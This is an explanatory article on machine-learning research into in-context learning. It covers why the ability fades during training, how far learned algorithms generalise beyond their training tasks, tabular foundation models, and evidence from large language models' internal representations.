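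Most of this fits the gating theory of Bryan Chan and colleagues, in which a network switches from in-context learning to memory once an item has appeared often enough. With more classes, each one appears less often, so the switch comes later. But the theory requires memory to eventually become more accurate than in-context learning. They acknowledge that it therefore does not explain why in-context learning fades when both strategies could solve the task.

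### The strategy that takes over

As in-context learning disappeared, the network still answered the training queries correctly. But it did poorly when the context contained no example of the query's class, so it had not simply switched to answering from memory.

In 2025, Singh et al. reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. The training data had 12,800 character classes, and each sequence contained two labelled examples and a query from the same class as one of them. They used four tests to distinguish between the possible strategies. In the table, A, B, C and D are characters whose usual labels are 11, 12, 13 and 14.

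| Test | Examples in the context | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | A–0, B–1 | A | 0 |
| Memory alone | C–13, D–14 | A | 11 |
| Hybrid | C–11, D–14 | A | 11 |
| Swapped labels | A–12, B–11 | A | 12 |

In the hybrid test, the context contains the right label, but next to the wrong character. A network that passes this test but fails the memory test must be using stored knowledge to choose among the labels in the context. In the swapped-label test, a network answers 12 if it relies mainly on the context and 11 if it relies mainly on stored knowledge.

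In-context learning appeared first and dominated for a while. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could both learn in context and use stored knowledge, but it shifted towards stored knowledge. By the end, it relied on stored knowledge in the swapped-label test and scored 98.7% on the hybrid test, where chance was 50%. From memory alone, it got only 0.08% right, compared with 0.008% by chance. Singh et al. call this later strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

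### Shared and competing parts

Both strategies use the second layer in the same way. In an induction head, the first layer records which image came before each label. The second layer then finds a record that resembles the query and copies the label that goes with it.

In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label instead of the image before it. Singh et al. believe this produces a record of what the label's class typically looks like, though they could not verify this directly. The second layer can then carry out the same search, finding the label whose usual character resembles the query, regardless of which image is next to it.

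To test this division of labour, they gave every saved version of the network the second-layer and output weights from the end of training. After the initial plateau, in-context learning still rose and fell almost exactly as before, so changes in the second layer had not caused the decline. When they instead froze the image processing and first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The strategies therefore compete for the first layer and share the second.

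Sharing also helps in-context learning emerge. Singh et al. trained a new network on data with different random labels in every sequence, a task that only in-context learning can solve. The network plateaued for a long time. A network given the final second-layer and output weights from the original run learned the same data quickly.

Those weights came from a network that had once learned in context, so they might have kept traces of that ability. Singh et al. therefore repeated the experiment with weights from a network trained only on hybrid-test sequences. Weights saved after about 10 million to 32 million sequences enabled in-context learning, but weights saved earlier or later did not. The second layer apparently has to develop far enough to be useful without becoming too specialised.

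This may also explain why a partly fixed labelling shortened the plateau for Kirsch and colleagues. Besides enlarging the gradients, the fixed labels may have helped the network build a part that in-context learning could reuse. Nobody has tested which effect occurred in their transformer.

When Singh et al. switched training from hybrid-only data to the ordinary bursty data, in-context learning appeared temporarily if the switch came early, but never appeared if the hybrid strategy had already formed.

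### Making the context as good as memory

Singh et al. summarised these interactions in a small mathematical model, whose loss has the form

(E_context + μ) × E_hybrid + α × overlap

The errors E_context and E_hybrid measure how far each strategy is from being fully learned. They share some parameters, which represent the second layer. The overlap term penalises developing both versions of the first layer at once. In-context learning develops faster because it has fewer parameters of its own to learn.

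Whether in-context learning lasts depends on the constant μ. If μ is 0.1, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of at least 0.1 × E_hybrid, so training continues to improve the hybrid strategy, which eventually replaces in-context learning. If μ is zero, perfect in-context learning removes this part of the loss, and the model keeps using it.

In the character task, copying from the context may be slightly worse because the matching example is a different drawing of the same character. Singh et al. removed this disadvantage by putting an exact copy of the query in the context. The labels were still fixed, so the model could still have relied on memory, but in-context learning persisted to the end of training. It also showed no sign of declining in 12-layer transformers, but that result is weaker evidence because fading is much slower in these models and had not finished in the comparison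 run either.

The small model captures the main pattern, but even slightly different networks can behave in more complicated ways. When Singh et al. added feed-forward layers and used only five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and later returned.

### Penalising large weights

In 2023, Singh and colleagues tried to preserve in-context learning by adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, to the loss. With a suitable strength, in-context learning no longer declined during the runs, but the network's memory faded instead. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning declined again and memory did not improve. Regularisation could thus determine which ability survived, but preserving both required stopping training at the right time.

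Weight decay reduced the fading when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when applied to attention alone. This fits the idea that the feed-forward layers store much of the memorised information.

Nguyen and Reddy show how a penalty can also cause fading. In their simplified model, once the network has learned to copy, the loss is approximately

m × e⁻ʷ + λw²/2

Here w is the weight given to the copied label and λ is the strength of the penalty on w. The quantity m starts near 1 and falls towards zero as the feed-forward part memorises the training items. The best w satisfies w × eʷ = m/λ. As m falls, copying reduces the loss less, but the penalty for a large w stays the same.

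With λ = 0.001, the best w is about 5.2 when m is 1, 1.7 when m is 0.01, and 0.09 when m is 0.0001. If the feed-forward part has no information about a new item, these values give the copied label a probability of 99%, 85% and 52%. The ability to copy fades because the training items hardly require it any more.

Without the penalty, w keeps growing in this model and in-context learning lasts. The networks of Singh and colleagues lost in-context learning even without a penalty, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. A difference in the tasks may account for the conflicting results. Nguyen and Reddy always put an exact copy of the query in the context, and in-context learning also persisted under that condition in the 2025 experiments.

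### Forgetting on purpose

A penalty on large weights does not preserve every kind of in-context learning. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied a model's ability to handle a word it has stored nothing about, which they call structural in-context learning. For example, a reader can tell from position alone that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective in "the gluck is wug". The researchers tested this ability by replacing words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, with random numbers.

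Researchers used a simple classifier to distinguish nouns from adjectives based on the internal representations of MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained to fill in missing words. Across saved versions of the models, the classifier's accuracy on random embeddings rose early in the models' training and then fell to chance. Structural learning also faded in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next word. The test may partly measure how unfamiliar the random embeddings are to the model, since trained embeddings presumably become less like random numbers as training continues.

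In a small artificial language, active forgetting prevented this kind of fading, but L2 regularisation did not. Anand and colleagues took the method from earlier work on multilingual models. It resets all the embeddings to random values at regular intervals, in this case every 1,000 steps, so the model can't rely on what they contain and has to use the context. The drawback is that the model also can't store useful knowledge about words in the embeddings.

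Anand and colleagues therefore introduced temporary forgetting, which resets the embeddings only for a set number of steps and then lets them train normally. The resulting models used memory for common words and context for rare and unseen ones. Stopping the resets later strengthened the preference for context. When word frequencies were highly skewed, models trained the ordinary way failed on rare words, while models trained with temporary forgetting were almost perfect on them.

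The method can also be adapted for an already trained model. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the words with random embeddings each time and restoring the originals afterwards. The model became much better at completing simple logical arguments that contained an unseen term, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not help. They describe this as a proof of concept, and it remained an open question whether temporary forgetting works in large-scale pretraining.

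### Larger language models

Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that skewed word frequencies and large vocabularies might be delaying transience in language models. They warned that transience could appear as developers train small models on more and more text. Researchers can now look for such a decline in saved versions of open models.

Two studies from late 2026 found no steady fading in OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether the model could retrieve the right label from the context when each label appeared only once. The model already favoured the right label after 630 billion tokens of training and still did at 3.9 trillion, by a slightly smaller margin. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) used a different in-context test. The model ranked the right answer first in 53% of cases at the end of the main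 training stage, and in 64% after another 5 billion tokens. The later training used different data, so the improvement may not come from longer training itself.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* instead found sudden reversals in OLMo 3 models trained on 9 to 90 times the data considered optimal for their size. In one test, the examples were subtraction and addition problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either work out the next problem or just continue the series. The 32-billion-weight model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

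A single training step barely changed these behaviours, and averaging five saved versions of the model reduced the swings without removing them. Larger models generalised more often but still showed the swings. The proposed explanation is that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which kind dominates.

These reversals differ from the transience in small models because the competing strategy in the arithmetic test is a pattern in the context, not stored knowledge. The models' switching on film reviews with reversed labels is more like that transience. Results also varied between data sets. The correlation between a model's scores on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43 over training, so a low score on one test does not mean that the model has lost in-context learning altogether.

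### Does generalisation above the threshold last?

Memorising has no obvious advantage when the context contains exact copies, but it always has one on a finite pool of regression tasks or Markov chains. General learning can last there only if something stops the network from memorising, and researchers disagree about whether anything does above the task-diversity threshold.

Raventós and colleagues concluded from their regression runs that generalisation above the threshold is permanent. The theory of Carroll and colleagues predicts that this generalisation should eventually end, but their networks kept generalising. One possible explanation they give is that gradient descent doesn't favour solutions the way Bayesian theory assumes.

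Wurgaft and colleagues think instead that generalisation fades slowly, because more tasks only postpone memorising. Turnbull and Simon also expect memorising to eventually replace generalisation. They trained a network with fixed internal features, so it could not build new circuits. Its error on new tasks fell over roughly the first million training sequences, as it learned the general solution, and rose again after about 10 million. General learning can therefore fade without competition between circuits.

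The third answer, from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, is that generalisation is temporary between two thresholds and permanent only above the second. This agrees with the idea that generalisation erodes slowly between the thresholds. Above the second, the accounts differ on whether memorising takes extremely long or never happens, and no finite training run can settle this directly.

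Limited storage may set the second threshold for the Markov network, but it does not easily explain the regression results. The eight-layer regression transformer stopped drifting towards memorisation at 2¹⁵ tasks, or only about 0.16 numbers per weight. The Markov network had about seven numbers per weight at its estimated second threshold. The comparison is crude because the problems and networks differ, but it suggests that the regression transformer had plenty of room to memorise. Either its generalisation would have faded with much longer training, or something other than storage prevented it from memorising.

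The view that generalisation is temporary has the strongest support, because several groups have directly observed it fade. The evidence that it can be permanent comes from training runs that ended before any decline and from a curve extrapolated beyond its data. Training networks of several sizes on the same large pool of tasks would help test whether storage capacity limits memorisation. If it does, the larger networks should eventually memorise the pool while the smaller ones keep generalising.

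## How far the learned algorithm carries beyond its training tasks

A model can keep learning in context throughout training and still be able to learn only tasks that resemble its training tasks. The conclusion we can draw from a test therefore depends on what was new in it, and "unseen" has three common meanings.

| What is new | With images of digits | With linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | New images, with a projection and labelling from training | New inputs x for a stored task w |
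| The task | A new projection and labelling | A new w from the same distribution |
| The family or dataset | Pictures of clothing | A curve instead of a linear function |

Most of the results so far concern new tasks from a familiar family. Raventós and colleagues found their regression threshold by testing on new lists w from the same normal distribution, and the Markov-chain experiments used new chains generated in the same way as the training chains. These tests can show that a model has done more than store its training tasks, but they can't show that it could learn a different kind of task. Kirsch and colleagues went further by testing transfer to other image collections. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) distinguishes between new examples, new tasks and new families of problems. The transformers it tested handled the first two but failed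 on new families.

### From digits to other images

Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained several learners on randomly transformed MNIST digits and tested them on six datasets. Each learner received 99 labelled examples and had to classify the 100th. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, where chance is about 10%. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

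| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 100 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 99.8 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 58.7 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 100 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 | 100 |

The transformer meta-trained on digits learned to classify clothing as well as one meta-trained on clothing. Transfer from clothing to digits was less complete. Each of the transformer's figures averages 768 predictions and has a margin of error of about three points, so small differences in the table mean little.

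To score perfectly on random data, the transformer only had to find an exact repeat of the query among the examples and copy its label. The dataset has just ten distinct images, each made of random pixels and given a random label. If the 99 examples are drawn at random, the chance that none of them matches the query is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.003%. The result does show that this procedure works on inputs that look nothing like digits. The LSTM scored only 59%, although it had just ten pairs to remember.

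Gradient descent is a weak baseline here. Kirsch and colleagues tuned it on MNIST, and the best version was a linear classifier that updates its weights once after each example, whereas ordinary training goes through the data many times. The transformer therefore learned more from a single pass, but this doesn't show that it outperforms a well-trained classifier. MAML's learned starting weights help less when tasks differ as much as they do under random projections.

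VSML, the most accurate method on every real dataset, is a network of small LSTMs that all share the same weights. This sharing makes its learning independent of the order of the pixels and labels, and leaves it little room to store facts about particular tasks. Changing the number of training tasks affected it only slightly. Its built-in symmetry provides part of what the transformer has to learn from thousands of tasks. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) places meta-learning methods on a scale from those with a lot of built-in structure to those that rely on the training data, with this transformer at the data end.

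### What pretrained features add

All the methods did poorly on photographs. After a random projection, the distances between images are almost the only information a learner can use. For digits on a black background, those distances predict the label fairly well. Two photographs of dogs can differ in almost every pixel, so a learner that compares pixels needs far more than 99 examples.

Kirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the pixels with features from a ResNet, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet photographs. They removed the network's last layer, applied random projections to the features and meta-trained on MNIST as before. With 100 examples, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%.

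The transformer was still meta-trained only on digits. The improvement came from the ResNet, which gives similar features to pictures of the same kind of object, so comparing the query with the examples works on photographs too. The learning procedure did not have to become more general because these features made the problem easier. The ResNet had also been trained on photographs, so CIFAR10 was less new to the whole system than to the transformer.

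Prior knowledge of this kind helps only when it suits the data. Features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, sped up learning on many datasets but not on images of house numbers. A learner without such knowledge can work on more kinds of data, but it has to learn everything from the examples.

### Coverage and the number of tasks

A training set can contain many tasks and still cover only a small part of the range of possible tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from the range they cover, using linear regression. Each task was a vector w of ten numbers with length 1, so it gives a direction, or a point on a sphere. They chose a central direction and trained each transformer only on tasks within a certain angle of it. At 15° the tasks come from a narrow cap around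 that direction, and at 180° they come from the whole sphere.

The main experiments drew a new task for every sequence, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited. Even so, transformers trained on tasks from caps of less than about 120° learned new tasks well only inside their cap. Those trained on larger caps learned tasks from the whole sphere about equally well, including tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. With noisy labels, this change occurred at about 135°.

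Given enough examples of a task outside the cap, the ideal predictor for that cap settles on the nearest direction inside it. For a 135° cap and a task at 175°, that direction is 40° away, so the mean squared error is 2 − 2 cos 40°, or about 0.47. The transformers' error was far lower. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, they generalised because they did not become the best possible predictors for their training tasks.

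Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps of different widths. Models trained on few tasks generally failed on new tasks, even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap learned new tasks inside it but not outside. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap could learn tasks from anywhere on the sphere.

The critical angle stayed near 120° when the number of layers or the dimension changed. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of all directions, so these models had few unseen directions left to generalise to. In three dimensions it contains only 75%, yet the transition came at about the same angle. The share of tasks seen in training therefore can't determine the threshold, and no theory yet explains the angle.

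Narrow training also had an advantage. Given a few examples of a task inside their cap, specialised models predicted better than ordinary least squares because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. The pretrained image features involved the same trade-off.

### Combining directions from different tasks

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* gives an exact account of coverage for the linear attention layer described earlier, which multiplies an estimate s of the task by a matrix Γ. For very long sequences, where s is close to w, it works as follows:

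1. The training tasks w come in two groups. Each group fills its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin), and the two subspaces are perpendicular.
2. The same Γ has to serve both groups, so it preserves every direction that either of them uses and suppresses the rest.
3. A new task that combines directions from both groups passes through Γ unchanged. The layer learns it correctly, although training had zero probability of producing it.
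4. If part of a new task lies outside the combined span of the two subspaces, Γ deletes that part, and more examples can't bring it back.

Suppose the training tasks are multiples of (1, 0, 0) and multiples of (0, 1, 0). The task (3, 4, 0) belongs to neither group, but the layer recovers it and correctly predicts 7 for the query (1, 1, 1). For the task (3, 4, 2), the right answer to the same query is 9, but the layer still estimates (3, 4, 0) and predicts 7, however many examples it receives.

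In general, if the training tasks span q dimensions and the test tasks lie at an angle θ to that span, the expected squared error is

q sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the noise that no predictor can remove. With q = 10, an angle of 30° adds 2.5 to the error. At 90° the addition is 10, as much as if the layer always predicted zero. Transformers of the GPT-2 type behaved in the same way, inside and outside the span. The formula also fits a result by Hill, Eyre and Creager that Goddard and colleagues cite, in which transformers failed on tasks perpendicular to all those in training.

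A model can fail on new tasks even when they lie within the span of its training tasks. The tasks in a 15° cap span all ten dimensions, yet training on them still produced a specialised model. Part of the reason may be that a full transformer need not share a symmetry of linear attention. When every label changes sign, a linear attention layer's prediction changes sign too, so a layer that can learn w can also learn −w. Training can instead make a full transformer's predictions depend on all the tasks pointing roughly the same way. This weakness could not show up in the GPT-2 experiments, because their training subspaces contained −w for every w.

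### Functions of a new kind

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested whether transformers can go beyond the kinds of function they trained on. They trained models on mixtures of two families, such as linear functions that use all 20 inputs and linear functions that use only two. The mixed model could infer from the examples which family a function came from, and it was nearly as accurate on each family as a model trained on that family alone. A model trained only on the two-input functions did badly on those that use all 20.

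Next they trained a model on straight lines and on cosine waves, and tested it on a weighted sum of a line and a wave. The predictions were reasonable if one component dominated. When both contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic and did not fit even the examples in the context. The model failed similarly on waves of extreme frequency, though it handled fairly rare frequencies. Training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

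In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion. Given examples of an unfamiliar function, their transformers behaved as if they were fitting those examples with a kind of function seen in training. When training had included several kinds, the models tended to use the one with the lowest error in the new context. Such a model learns from the examples, but only within the kinds of function it saw in training.

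The GPT-2 experiments on subspaces seem to contradict the failure on sums. After training on multiples of three cosine curves, one curve per sequence, a transformer could also learn weighted sums of the three, and the same was true of three polynomials. The results probably differ because those three curves never changed, so a sum had only three unknown weights, whereas the waves of Yadlowsky and colleagues could have any frequency, which the model also had to infer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by gradually increasing the number of curves.

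Generalization also depends on whether the training tasks combine functions. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, models trained on several families of functions separately struggled to learn combinations of them, but a model trained on one particular combination readily learned other combinations of the same functions.

Yan and colleagues show that generalising beyond the training tasks can also require a different internal representation. A model that identifies stored tasks can represent its answer as a blend of their task vectors. If the predictions for new tasks vary in more dimensions than those vectors span, blending is not enough, and the model has to represent statistics of the context itself, such as symbol counts or the ridge-regression solution.

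### Tabular foundation models

The most successful practical use of meta-training on artificial tasks is predicting entries in tables, such as whether a customer will repay a loan. A tabular foundation model reads the labelled rows of a table as examples and predicts the labels of the other rows without changing its weights. The first version of TabPFN, which introduced the approach, handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model that can take a million rows and 6,000 columns.

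*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by Neuralk-AI, describes the program that generates the training tables for one such family. The program draws a random network of variables and gives each variable a random linear, smooth or step-like function of the ones that feed into it. It then runs the network to produce rows, picks some variables as columns and another as the label, and discards tables whose label the columns can't predict. Half of the tables also have missing entries.

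Training on tables from this generator pushes the model towards the predictor that generalises across everything the generator can produce. According to *Seldon TFM family*, the model works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones. Developers therefore try to make the generator cover more kinds of table. The generator for TabICL, another model, also includes functions made from decision trees. A study of mixed generators found that their variety and distinctness both affected results on real tables.

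Every real table is new to a model trained only on synthetic tables. Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN, notes that TabPFN-2.6 was trained this way, so test data can't have leaked into its training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares real with synthetic training data but wrongly counts TabPFN-2.6 among the models trained on real tables, which undermines that part of the comparison.

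The baselines are also much stronger than the single-pass gradient descent in the image experiments. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, they include boosted decision trees and neural networks that are trained and tuned separately on each table. In September 2026, the best version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first and beat the strongest conventional model in 96% of comparisons. By mid-November, Seldon was fourth among 109 entries, and its smaller version, with only 27 million weights, was seventh.

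The failures appear when the labelled rows and the rows to predict come from different sources. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets, including "grouped" ones, where a model might have to make predictions for a hospital that is absent from the labelled rows. Three tabular foundation models did best on small datasets and on those split at random into labelled and unlabelled rows. Conventional models did best on grouped and very large datasets. Scoring partly explains the result for very large datasets, because two of the three foundation models ran only on tables with up to 100,000 training rows and were given a default random forest's score on larger ones.

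For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added grouped tables, very wide tables and columns with many categories to the generator. The model then ranked first overall on the same benchmark. On grouped data, it matched the best conventional models for datasets with up to 100,000 rows, although tuned neural networks still led when larger tables were included. We would expect this improvement if the generator's coverage had been the problem. But the improvement can't be attributed to the generator alone, because the new version also had a wider network and a better encoding of table entries, and on some grouped datasets it was given each row's group.

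Some gaps have causes other than a change of source. *Seldon TFM family* includes ten artificial tests that each target one weakness. In one, the label depends on whether eight binary columns contain an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single column flips the label, so the most similar rows point to the wrong answer. Only three of the models tested solved it, two of them from the Seldon family.

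## Whether language models generalise in the same way

A tabular model's developers write the program that generates its training tasks, so they know which kinds of table the tasks include. A language model's training text comes from web pages, books and computer code, and nothing in it marks where one task ends and another begins. A page that lists countries with their capitals is much like a sequence of labelled examples. Most pages lack this structure, but the model still has to infer the topic, the language and the writer's style from the start of a page to predict the rest.

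The number of tasks in such text depends on how finely one divides them. Translation from English could count as one task, one per target language, or one per language and subject. Without a definite number, researchers can't tell whether a language model is above a task-diversity threshold, and they have no list of tasks from which to calculate a memorising predictor to compare the model with. They also can't hold back some tasks and be sure that nothing like them occurs in trillions of words, so they have to invent test material that the training text is unlikely to contain, such as arbitrary labels or the laws of a fictional country.

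Developers also train the models that people use further, usually on instructions with good responses and then with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Instruction data resemble meta-training more than raw text does, because people assemble them from many separate tasks. A test of a finished model therefore can't show whether an ability came from the raw text or from a later stage of training.

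### What can be measured in text

Some factors from the small experiments have a counterpart that researchers can measure, but the number of tasks does not.

| Factor | In the small experiments | In text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Set by the researcher | No agreed count |
| Burstiness | Share of sequences in which the query's class recurs | How strongly a word's appearances cluster in a few documents |
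| Rare items | Exponent of the Zipfian distribution | Word frequencies |
| Repetition | How often a task or example recurs | Duplicate documents and repeated phrases |
| Unseen tasks | New draws from a known distribution | Invented material, with no known distribution |

A surname, for example, may appear 20 times in one news article and not at all in the next thousand. Text clearly has these properties, but to find out whether they cause in-context learning, researchers have to change what the model trains on.

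In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023), Han, Simig and colleagues searched pretraining text for a small set of passages that most helped a model learn in context. Further training on these passages improved its in-context learning by up to 18%. The passages were no more closely related to the test tasks than randomly chosen ones, but they contained more rare words, which fits Stephanie Chan's results with rare characters. However, distant context also helped less than average in predicting these passages, so the rare words may not have caused the improvement.

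*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Yanda Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test. It examines pairs of phrases within a passage that follow a similar template, such as two sentences that each give a person's name and then a profession. Removing these parallel structures from the training data reduced in-context accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for random removals. The drop remained when the researchers set aside exact repetitions. Parallel structures are a kind of burstiness in which a pattern recurs instead of a word.

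Exact repetition seems to matter less. For *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), Sahin, Feucht and colleagues left the training text unchanged but excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted (31.7% of the total). The resulting model was much worse at copying. On 21 tasks whose answer did not appear in the context, it did about as well overall as an ordinary model, and better on 13 of them. In the handwritten-character experiments, the right label was always in the context, so a model only needed to learn to copy. Language models apparently have other ways to learn in context, and these can develop while copying is weak.

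### The early dispute

The argument over what language models do with examples began with *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021). The paper assumes that each document has a hidden concept, such as a topic or format, that shapes its text. A model trained on such documents learns to infer the concept from the start of a document. Given a prompt with examples, it infers the concept they share and continues accordingly. Such a model is the memorising predictor, with concepts in place of tasks. Transformers and LSTMs trained on a small artificial language both learned in context this way, but failed when the prompt came from a concept absent from training.

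*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) supports this view with evidence from real models. It tested 12 language models, including GPT-3, by giving them examples with randomly assigned labels, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy fell only slightly, whereas a model that was learning the rule from the examples should have done much worse. The examples still helped, but mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer.

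The result didn't hold for all models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels consistently instead of randomising them. Small models kept giving the usual answers, while large ones increasingly followed the reversed labels. The large models could also learn from labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction training improved the models' use of such labels, but it strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of words even more.

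Reversing two labels is a weak test of learning, however. As with the swapped labels for dogs and cats, the examples need to supply only one bit of information, and "give the opposite answer" is a familiar instruction. Ten arbitrary labels can be assigned to ten classes in about 3.6 million ways, so specifying one assignment takes almost 22 bits. A model that learns such an assignment from examples is unlikely to have stored it as a task, though it may still use stored knowledge to tell the classes apart.

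Jane Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated task identification, which they call task recognition, from task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They gave models some examples with random labels, which can only help a model recognise the task, and others that consistently used meaningless symbols as labels, which force it to learn which symbol goes with which class. Task recognition improved little with model size or the number of examples, while task learning improved with both. Testing a small model with few examples could therefore suggest that language models only retrieve tasks, while testing a large model with many examples could suggest that they learn them.

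In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues adapted the shuffled labels of meta-learning to language models. They fine-tuned models on ordinary classification tasks with arbitrary symbols in place of the labels, so the models could no longer rely on the labels' meanings. Afterwards, the models followed reversed labels much better and scored up to 18.2% higher on problems about transforming lists, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Shuffling labels, the earlier remedy for memorisation, thus works on language models too, though these models could already learn in context before the fine-tuning.

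### Separate directions for stored and new tasks

Altering the labels in prompts tests only a model's behaviour. Yan and colleagues looked for the two abilities in the internal states of transformers. They began with small transformers whose training tasks they knew, which involved weighted dice, Markov chains and linear regression.

After a long sequence from one training task, the state at a middle layer settles near a point that is typical of that task. Subtracting the average state from this point gives the task vector, θ. After a shorter sequence, the state is approximately

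average state + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + a part that depends on the current item

where the shares β are at least zero and add up to one. In networks trained on three tasks, the shares closely followed the posterior over those tasks. For the three urns described at the start, 4 reds in 10 draws gave probabilities of 69%, 29% and 2%. A network with this geometry would represent them as a point inside a triangle, nearest to the corner for the 50% urn. More draws would move the point towards one corner.

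To check that the network uses these shares, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones. The network's predictions moved towards those of the new mixture. For Markov chains, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

They then trained networks on three common tasks and varying numbers of rare ones. With few rare tasks, the state on a new task stayed largely within the plane of the three common task vectors. With many rare tasks, it moved into directions almost perpendicular to that plane. Deleting each set of directions separately had very different effects, and the table gives the share of the benefit from context that each deletion removed.

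| | Task-vector plane deleted: common tasks | Task-vector plane deleted: new tasks | Other directions deleted: common tasks | Other directions deleted: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A figure above 100% means that the network did worse than if the context had given it no benefit. Deleting the same number of random directions removed only 2–3% of that benefit. One small network can therefore use largely separate parts of its state to identify its common tasks and to learn new ones.

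The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues examined 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on 12 word tasks such as giving antonyms or translating from English to French. They also made unfamiliar versions of the tasks by changing the input word or the answer in an unnatural way. As examples accumulated, states for the ordinary tasks moved towards the right corner of the triangle, while states for the unfamiliar versions stayed nearly perpendicular to it. Gemma-3-4B did not follow this pattern.

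In a large network, a state can easily be nearly perpendicular to a given plane by chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the state at each position has 3,584 numbers, and a random direction has on average only 2/3,584, or 0.06%, of its squared length in a given plane. For the small networks, the researchers knew every training task, compared their results with random directions, and showed by deletion that the perpendicular part mattered. In a pretrained model, a state outside the plane of three chosen tasks could belong to a fourth stored task that nobody measured. Yan and colleagues describe this evidence as observational and leave causal tests in pretrained models to later work.

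In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received between 0 and 128 statements by one of three invented personas and had to write another statement. The share for the right persona rose from one third to 0.95 as the number of statements increased. This looks like a posterior becoming more certain, but nobody can calculate the correct posterior for such statements, so the result shows only that the change is in the right direction.

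Task vectors also don't exist for every kind of data. Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences with hidden strings of balanced brackets, where an opening bracket can be far from its partner. At the positions that required matching distant brackets, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the network's state. The network had kept track of the whole bracket string so far. Computer code and long sentences contain similar dependencies, so task vectors may describe simple word tasks much better than most of what a language model does.

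### New meanings that a model encodes but doesn't use

A model may hold new information in its state without being able to apply it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using ordinary words that took on a new meaning within the prompt. In one version, each of 16 unrelated words stood for a square on a 4 × 4 grid. The prompt didn't show the grid, but it contained a long random walk over it, in which each word was followed by the word for a neighbouring square.

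To measure whether the model had worked out the map, the researchers compared its internal representations of the words, h, by dividing

the sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words by the same sum over all pairs

A low ratio means neighbours have similar representations. Suppose three words A, B and C lie on a line in that order and each representation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the ratio is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. If they are 0, 2 and 1, it is (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.83. In three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B, the ratio generally fell as the walk got longer. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the models had learned something from the context that they could not have stored during training.

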